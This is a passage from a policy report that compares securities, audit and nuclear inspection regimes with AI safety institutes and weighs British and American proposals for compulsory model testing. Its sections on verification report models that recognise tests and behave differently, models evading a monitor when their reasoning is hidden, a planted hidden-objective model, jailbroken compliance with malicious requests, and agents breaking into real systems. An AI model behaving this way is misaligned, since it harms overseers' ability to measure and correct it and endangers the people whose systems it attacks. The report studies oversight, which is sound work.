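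The Portuguese regulator can refuse an SEC request if helping would break Portuguese law, if the request does not follow the memorandum, or if Portuguese authorities have already begun a criminal case against the same person on the same facts. It can also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which leaves considerable room to avoid politically sensitive cases. It must give its reasons and consult the SEC.

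IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the organization screens applicants. A regulator answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws that support each answer. A verification team from other member regulators compares the answers with the legal texts and usually asks for more detail. The team shows the applicant a draft report before sending it to a larger screening group, which makes a recommendation. Three senior IOSCO committee chairs make the final decision, and the applicant can ask IOSCO's board to review it. The process often takes several months.

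A regulator whose application fails learns which provisions of the memorandum it lacks the legal authority to meet. It can then commit to seeking that authority, join a separate list of members that have done so, and apply again when the law has changed. It can show its parliament exactly which missing powers are keeping the country out. IOSCO later added an incentive by requiring regulators to sign the memorandum before becoming full members.

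Some countries did change their laws. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reported in 2010 that two regulators on the list had closed the gaps in their powers. By then 67 jurisdictions had qualified as signatories, and another 43 had been screened but still had legal obstacles to remove. IOSCO counted 131 signatories in its 2026 work programme. These figures do not show how many parliaments acted because of the memorandum, since some may have planned the reforms anyway.

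The screening checks what a regulator may legally do, but not whether it will answer requests promptly or has enough staff to do so. The teams that carry out the screening are not experts in each applicant's law. After joining, signatories monitor one another. If one becomes unwilling or unable to help, the others can recommend a deadline for improvement, a full review, public notice of the failure, suspension or removal. None of these measures can force the regulator to hand over a document, although removal would end its right to ask for help under the memorandum.

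### What the memorandum changed

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Signatories made 56 requests for information in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* reports 520 requests in 2006 and more than 1,600 in 2010.

Part of this growth in requests comes from the larger membership. Eight regulators form 28 pairs that can help each other, while 129 form 8,256. Cross-border trading also grew, so there was more to investigate. The number of requests does not measure how many answers were complete or led to a successful case.

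Because countries signed the memorandum in different years, economists have been able to look for its effects on investment and enforcement. In *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (2020), Mark Lang, Mark Maffett, James Omartian and Roger Silvers found that mutual funds invested more in a foreign country after its regulator and their own had both signed. In *Cross-Border Cooperation between Securities Regulators* (2020), Silvers found that the SEC took more enforcement action against foreign companies listed in the United States once it could use the memorandum to get help from their home regulators, and that these companies' shares became easier to trade.

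A country that changes its laws to join may also be improving its markets in other ways that could attract investors. Comparing pairs of countries helps to separate the two explanations. Generally safer markets in Brazil, for example, should attract funds from every country, while the memorandum should have the strongest effect on funds whose own regulators had also signed. The evidence suggests that investors valued the cooperation itself, although other changes could still account for some of the increase.

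In 2017 IOSCO approved a stronger version of the memorandum. According to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, signatories can obtain and share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and can compel people to attend interviews. The new version has spread more slowly. Three regulators joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). Joining requires broader legal powers, which some members may lack.

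### When members' interests conflict

Most countries benefit from catching people who commit fraud across borders, but cooperation is harder when a common rule would burden some countries much more than others. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, argues that networks can solve fairly simple coordination problems but are likely to fail where states have reasons to resist or break a standard.

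Verdier summarized the argument in 2009 for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law. Regulators answer to legislatures, courts and interest groups at home, so they cannot simply pursue the policy that is best for the world. Trade negotiators might accept a costly banking rule in return for lower tariffs on their farmers' exports, but bank supervisors cannot make that deal because they do not control tariffs. Regulators who disagree therefore tend to weaken the standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer. A regulator may later come under pressure to depart from the agreed standard, and the network has few ways to detect this and no way to punish it.

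Verdier's main example is the Basel Committee's 1988 agreement on bank capital. It raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Committee was essentially powerless to stop this. Its next agreement, Basel II, tied the capital that banks had to hold more closely to their own methods of managing risk, which Verdier attributes largely to the banks' influence.

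The 2013 article compares five aims of international cooperation in finance:

| Aim | Result, according to Verdier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help one another supervise firms and enforce laws | Largely successful | The IOSCO memorandum and the Basel Concordat |
| Remove barriers by aligning national rules | Largely successful, though slow | International accounting standards |
| Raise standards where there is strong domestic resistance | Numerous setbacks | Offshore financial centres |
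| Keep rules for safer banking strict | Gains rarely last | The 1988 capital agreement |
| Prevent states from making a shared problem worse by acting alone | Generally unsuccessful | When a global bank fails, countries often seize local assets for their own creditors |

Verdier explains these results by the interests of regulators, large financial firms and the governments of powerful states. An initiative usually needs strong support from at least one of these groups and no serious resistance from the other two. The IOSCO memorandum easily met these conditions. It increased regulators' authority without taking away their discretion, and few large firms would openly oppose action against fraud. Powerful states had the most use for it. In its 2010 financial year, the SEC made 605 requests for help to foreign authorities and answered 457 requests from them.

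*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), published on the same blog, defends networks. It points out that governments also break treaties, so networks should be judged by whether they fail more often than other international institutions. Large treaty bodies can sign up nearly every country and then become slow or inactive. The reply also argues that coordination is an achievement even when all sides benefit, as they do in a contract, and that specialists may notice chances to cooperate that diplomats would miss.

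These are good reasons not to dismiss networks, but they do not answer Verdier's point about conflicting interests. The defender concedes much of this point, noting that the Basel Committee and IOSCO had barely responded to the financial crisis then under way and that the G20 group of governments had taken the lead. The defender ends the reply by offering networks "two cheers, rather than three".

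Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, studied several networks that included the SEC and noted that scholars may judge a network by its power, control or effectiveness. A network that spreads a standard widely could do well on one measure and badly on another if members apply the standard loosely. Since the crisis, the Basel Committee has raised its capital standards and published reviews of members' rules, which partly addresses Verdier's concern about monitoring.

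### Audit inspections in China

In a dispute between the United States and China over auditors, a national law broke a deadlock that cooperation agreements could not. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, including audit firms based abroad. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and the protection of state secrets.

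The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and Chinese authorities signed a memorandum in 2013 on exchanging audit documents for investigations, but it did not provide for regular inspections, and the PCAOB found the cooperation inadequate. China's securities regulator had also signed IOSCO's 2002 memorandum, which focuses on records of trades and who made them. Unlike the 2017 version, it does not specifically cover auditors' working papers.

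In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. In July 2022 the SEC added the online retailer Alibaba to its list of companies at risk of a ban.

The PCAOB signed a new agreement with the Chinese authorities on 26 August 2022 that allowed it to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors' staff. More than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong between September and November. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

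The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023. Inspectors reviewed four audits by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. In all four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's, they found serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the PCAOB tends to choose riskier audits, so these results do not represent the firms' work as a whole. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said that the number of problems was consistent with first inspections in other countries. The PCAOB had been unable to check for such problems until 2022.

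Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a combined $7 million for failing to stop staff from sharing answers to internal training tests.

The inspections still required China's consent, because American law gives American inspectors no right to enter an office in Shanghai. The threat of delisting gave China a strong reason to agree, because its companies wanted to keep raising money from American investors. A country with a small stock market could pass the same law and get no response. The American approach fits Verdier's view that powerful states often settle conflicts by acting on their own.

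The PCAOB reviews its access every year. If China obstructs inspections again, the board can declare that it no longer has full access, and after two consecutive years the SEC would have to ban trading in the affected companies' shares.

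## What can a network of institutes without legal powers verify?

The international network of AI safety institutes has developed shared methods for testing models, but it has never checked whether a developer told the truth or kept a promise. Its members can learn a lot about models that anyone can download, and about whatever willing developers show them. They have no reliable way to find out what an unwilling developer has withheld. IOSCO lets a securities regulator sign its memorandum only if the regulator has the legal power to obtain evidence, but an institute needs no such power to join the network.

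### Three joint exercises

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members without a safety institute sent officials from another government office.

Before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a small trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download the model's weights, so the institutes needed no special access from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented claims when answering questions about a text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the trial as a proof of concept.

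Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The participants tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and examined how well AI models grade such tests compared with people (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied by language. Institutes rely on automatic grading to get through thousands of answers. If a grader handles Telugu poorly, it might mark a dangerous answer as a refusal, making the tested model look safer than it is.

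The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It took part as a fellow tester, a year before it could impose fines. The participants focused more on methodological problems than on the results for particular models.

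Two institutes can report very different results for the same agent if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose an agent breaks into a practice network in 20% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. Another that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89%, since the chance of failing ten independent attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both institutes have measured the agent correctly, but a minister who saw only the two percentages might think they had tested different agents.

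After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out that the new name omits "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a shift of focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the members have since published a list of practices they agree on for automated tests, along with questions they have not settled. They continued this work at a later meeting in Seoul.

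The new name fits the work the network was already doing. None of the three exercises tested whether a developer had followed its own safety policy, disclosed its test results or supplied the right version of a model. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. Shared methods are still useful for verification, because institutes that run tests differently cannot confirm one another's findings.

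### Five steps

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can help anyone make a biological weapon. An institute would have to complete five steps to verify this, and the claim would remain unconfirmed if any of them failed.

| Step | How it can fail | Role of legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Know that the model exists | The developer uses a model internally and tells nobody | Irrelevant for released models; necessary for a dependable list of the others |
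| Obtain the genuine model | The developer refuses, or supplies a different version | Irrelevant if the weights are public; helpful if the developer is willing; necessary if it is not |
| Measure it validly | The test misses an ability, or the model behaves differently during tests | Irrelevant to the design of the test; helpful for getting internal records |
| Report the result | The developer blocks or redacts the report | Helpful; necessary if the evidence is confidential and the developer will not release it |
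| Have the report matter | The developer ignores it | Necessary if the developer resists, though another body can hold the power |

The second step can fail even when a developer cooperates. An institute that tests a model on the developer's servers sends questions and receives answers, so it has to trust the developer about which version produced them. Software engineers commonly check that two files are identical by running each through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if the file changes. An institute could compare the fingerprints of the model it tested and the one that customers use, but only if the developer let it take fingerprints on both sets of computers.

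### How access and test quality combine

The share of breaches that an institute finds equals the share submitted to it multiplied by the share of those that its test detects. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Share submitted | Share the test detects | Share of all breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, strong test | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Compulsory access, strong test | 1 | 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
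| Compulsory access, weak test | 1 | 0.4 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

Making tests compulsory doubles the share of breaches found if the tests remain as good at finding them. The share stays the same if the tests become half as good, which could happen if developers stopped volunteering the help that evaluators need to run difficult tests.

The first column counts only models that breach a rule, so an institute's overall coverage can be misleading. For example, ten of 100 models might be in breach. If developers submit 85 of the 90 compliant models and five of the ten in breach, the institute can truthfully report that it sees 90% of all models. If its test then detects four of the five breaching models it receives, it misses six of the ten, including five that were never submitted.

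In this example, half of the withheld models are in breach, compared with one in 86 of those that passed the test. An institute would therefore have good reason to suspect a developer that withheld a model. But developers may withhold models for reasons other than a breach. AISI went without new American models for a time in autumn 2026, possibly because of a request from the White House.

Nobody knows the real value of either number. AISI does not publish a list of the models it requested but did not receive. A test's detection rate is even harder to establish, because evaluators cannot count the dangers they missed.

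Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, its staff trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model as a customer can, failed. One experiment with four teams gives a very rough estimate, but it suggests that the kind of access a developer grants can affect the detection rate.

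### Models that anyone can download

The network can verify the most about models with public weights. An institute can copy such a model to its own computers, remove the safeguards and test it for as long as it likes. The developer cannot prevent this or supply a special version for testing.

CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in this way and published the results in September 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%. CAISI belongs to a government that wants customers to choose American technology, so readers had reason to want a second opinion. An institute in Singapore or Paris could download the same weights and repeat the test without asking DeepSeek or CAISI.

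A network is well suited to this work. Ten institutes could run an agreed test on identical files, compare the results and trace any disagreement to a difference in method. They could share everything, because none of it would be a developer's secret. Smaller institutes that American developers have no reason to cooperate with could take part on equal terms.

Institutes can test a released model without legal powers, but they cannot establish from these tests how the developer trained it, what the developer found in its own tests or whether the developer has a stronger version in-house. The results also come too late to prevent the release. If an institute finds that a downloadable model gives useful help with a pathogen, people may already have thousands of copies that no authority can recall.

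OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, so an institute cannot test those models this way.

### Models that only the company uses

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one such model, called Model 2. In July 2026 it was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders knew about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. A developer that said nothing would leave few traces, since satellite images and electricity use can reveal a data centre but not which models it runs.

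Evaluators can get surprisingly far inside a company that consents. Like an AI safety institute, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has no legal right of access and sees only what developers allow. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risk that agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Other developers, such as xAI, are not listed, and METR could not require them to take part.

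Preparing to show records to an outsider can also expose something a company has missed. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had overlooked some transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software had picked out and found no other case as serious.

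In the bank studies, Portuguese banks similarly began to correct their lending as soon as an inspection started. But bank inspectors then read the files themselves. Anthropic carried out the larger search with its own model and definition of severity, so the finding that there were no more serious cases is the company's own.

### Tests that models recognise

Even a genuine model can mislead evaluators if it behaves differently during a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). An artificial setting can reveal the test, for instance if a simulated company has only three employees and no old emails. A model that recognises the test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer.

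Car makers have caused the same problem deliberately. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the standard laboratory test for exhaust emissions and turned up the pollution controls during the test. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University, who had no legal powers, measured the cars' emissions on the road and found them many times higher than in the laboratory. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold the certificates it needed to sell the next year's cars.

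The researchers could detect the deception because they could drive an ordinary car on an ordinary road. AI evaluators have no easy equivalent. They can buy the same service as other customers, but they need to know how the model behaves in millions of other people's conversations and inside the developer's offices. The developer holds the records of that behavior, and privacy law may limit whom it can show them to.

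Evaluators have often looked for signs that a model recognises a test in its written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before answering. A model might write that a scenario looks staged, which warns the evaluator not to trust the result. This evidence is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a second AI system monitored their actions. Recent models evaded this monitor more often when it could not read their reasoning.

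In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI had forecast the decline in May, after interviewing 25 experts. It could measure the change because developers had voluntarily let it test models before release. AISI says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

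Tests alone may not show why a model behaves well. After Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a British cybersecurity exercise in July, AISI and Anthropic both examined how it and other models behaved in similar conditions. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, but either would lead to good behaviour in a test that a model recognises.

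Legal powers would not make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but they could give evaluators records of its behaviour in ordinary use to compare with its behaviour in tests. Evaluators would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people who talk of verifying and auditing AI companies are "putting the cart before the horse". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Bank examiners, by contrast, could use accounting rules that others had already written.

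Cotra's argument applies most strongly to predictions of catastrophe. Some important claims are much simpler, such as whether a test environment had internet access, which version of a model ran on a certain date, or when an employee first reported a problem. An auditor needs records to check these claims, but doesn't need any advance in the science of evaluation.

### What METR could and could not settle at Anthropic

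The most detailed evidence on consensual access comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR published its first review of that report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to conclude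 that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Voluntary access made that last finding possible, since no outsider could have reached it from public documents. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the report was accurate. They could not check whether the company had left out a failed test, or whether the monitoring system caught as much as the company claimed. The Portuguese inspectors, by contrast, read individual loan files and found hundreds of millions of euros in unrecorded losses, which a review of the banks' published accounts would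 probably have missed.

In November, METR published a second assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it more access this time, sharing a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

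Part of the disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that the increase was considerable but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read the private version could know how close the estimate was to two.

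METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. But an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa that wanted to check METR's reasoning would still lack the main evidence and, like other readers, would have to take much of the assessment on trust.

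The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and many of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

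Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties with employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

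The hardest objection to answer is that METR has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The objection that METR is too close to the company is weaker, because its October and November reviews both publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But METR depended on the company for further access when it published them, and outsiders cannot know what it would have written without that dependence.

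### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Supporters of a network without legal powers can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material but cannot fine or arrest anyone. Its inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with each country's declarations. If they find a serious discrepancy, the agency's board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. A network of AI institutes might likewise supply findings and leave enforcement to others.

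Unlike AI safety institutes, the IAEA's inspectors have a legal right of access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, and each of those countries signs an agreement that sets out what inspectors may see.

Refusing an IAEA inspection has consequences because the agency has a right of access. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the site, and chemical analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste stores in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency's board then reported the country to the Security Council for breaking its agreement with the agency. When a developer refuses to let AISI see a model, AISI has no breach of agreement to report.

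The North Korean case also depended on physical evidence. Plutonium leaves traces that a government cannot easily remove, and making it takes large, specialised buildings. An AI model is a set of files that a company can copy to another data centre in hours, and deleting a copy leaves nothing for an inspector to sample.

Even with those advantages, inspectors with treaty rights did not find everything. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found the rest only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared locations, in countries that accept it. A network that sees only the models developers submit is in a weaker position than the inspectors in Iraq were.

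The nuclear inspection arrangement most like AI testing is the one for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These countries choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep their weapons programmes closed to inspectors. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

Enforcement is uncertain even when a monitoring body gives an early and accurate warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave such a warning about North Korea, but the country still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The AI network does not yet have a body like the UN Security Council to warn. Its members report to their own governments, and only the EU AI Office can act on its own findings.

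Without a treaty, the institutes could still adopt the IAEA's practice of publishing refusals. AISI could list the models it requested, the dates it received them and the conditions that developers attached. Outsiders could then estimate the share of models submitted, and withholding a model would do some damage to a developer's reputation. But AISI would risk losing access to the next model, because it needs the cooperation of the developers on the list.

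## Should AI safety institutes be given legal powers?

Some legislators want to give public bodies a legal right to test AI models without developers' consent. A parliament could give that right to an AI safety institute or to a separate regulator that the institute advises. It could also leave access voluntary, which British ministers prefer for most models.

### Three options and their supporters

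The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, comes closest to the first option. It would let CAISI, which has no authority over developers today, limit what they do. In Britain, a member of the House of Lords proposed something similar in June 2026, asking ministers to let AISI delay or prevent launches. This option is attractive because the people who understand a test result could act on it. CAISI's evaluations reportedly had little influence when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models that month.

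South Korea has a version of the second option, in which its institute does the research and its science minister can demand documents and give orders. Two committees of the British Parliament also want new legal powers over AI companies, and both treat AISI as separate from the regulator.

The British government defends the third option, and AISI has not asked for powers. In oral evidence to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust. The government's critics agree, but conclude that trust requires a law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but says its path is "delicate" as calls for regulation grow.

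### What two British committees want

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

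Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed in November and identifies ten gaps. Six concern what a public body can find out or forbid: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, incident reporting, and the power to restrict or halt deployment. The other four are undefined levels of acceptable risk, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, unclear liability, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

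The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants researchers to inform decisions about which risks society should accept, but wants the government to make them, because it is accountable to Parliament. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff that AISI depends on. Both aims are reasons for having a regulator separate from AISI.

The committee also proposes that developers have a statutory duty to prevent harm. British workplace law places a similar duty on employers, who must keep staff safe so far as is reasonably practicable and work out most of the precautions themselves. This duty would oblige developers to look for dangers that AISI had not thought to test for. But a regulator would struggle to prove a breach without seeing the developer's records, so it would also need the power to demand information.

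The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, though those businesses are often less able to identify or prevent harm. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole supply chain.

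Much of the human rights committee's evidence concerned harm from AI in use, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition without consent, and profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners. A regulator could investigate these by following up complaints and checking decisions about real people. It would need different staff to find out whether an unreleased model can attack a power grid. One regulator could do both jobs if Parliament funded both.

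### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers oppose a general law on independent testing because Britain might lose access to foreign technology, but in October they asked Parliament for a narrower power.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, updates the rules requiring operators of services such as energy, transport and healthcare to protect their computer systems. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to deal with AI-powered threats and the risk of losing control of AI. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across essential services, and ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed.

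The government tabled a new clause within days. Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. The government could penalise companies that did not comply, but the clause would not require developers to get a licence.

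The clause would apply to developers through their customers. Suppose an electricity company schedules repairs with an AI agent that runs on an American model. Smith explains that the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, even if anyone can download the model's weights. The British rules on critical suppliers to banks work similarly.

This design limits what the clause could do for AISI. The clause probably would not reach a model that a developer uses only in its own offices, because the developer does not supply that model to any British power station. The bill is also about the security of networks and information systems, so it is a poor basis for asking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

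When ministers introduced the bill, its highest penalty for serious breaches was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the same maximum applied to an AI developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the fine could reach £800 million, compared with a maximum of £600 million under the EU AI Act.

In late October the clause was still a proposed amendment. Smith complained that the government had tabled it at the last stage when substantial changes could be made, and expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The complaint is fair, whatever the merits of the power. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commons business committee had said it would assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it was hearing.

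Carla Baker, who runs British policy for the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that a reporting duty would depend on whom it covered and how the law defined a "frontier" model and an "incident". She also wanted companies to monitor what their agents do as they run. She noted that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A legal deadline for reporting would not have helped until somebody noticed the intrusion.

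### Three bills in the US Congress

Pressure for a federal law grew over the summer and autumn of 2026. In August a group of senators responded to the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models with a letter arguing that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statutory framework, and that companies and their customers would benefit from clear rules (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

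In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

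*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows how they differ on the powers to license, examine and give orders.

| Power | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) |
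|---|---|---|---|
| To license | No general approval requirement | Yes; an advanced model needs approval before release | No general licence, but models must meet government standards |
| To enter and examine | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal or external use |
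| To give orders | The government can block a dangerous model | The government can block a dangerous model | The government can block a model, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest on the other powers too. It would require developers to report incidents and would let the government impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. They also note that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research by requiring human oversight.

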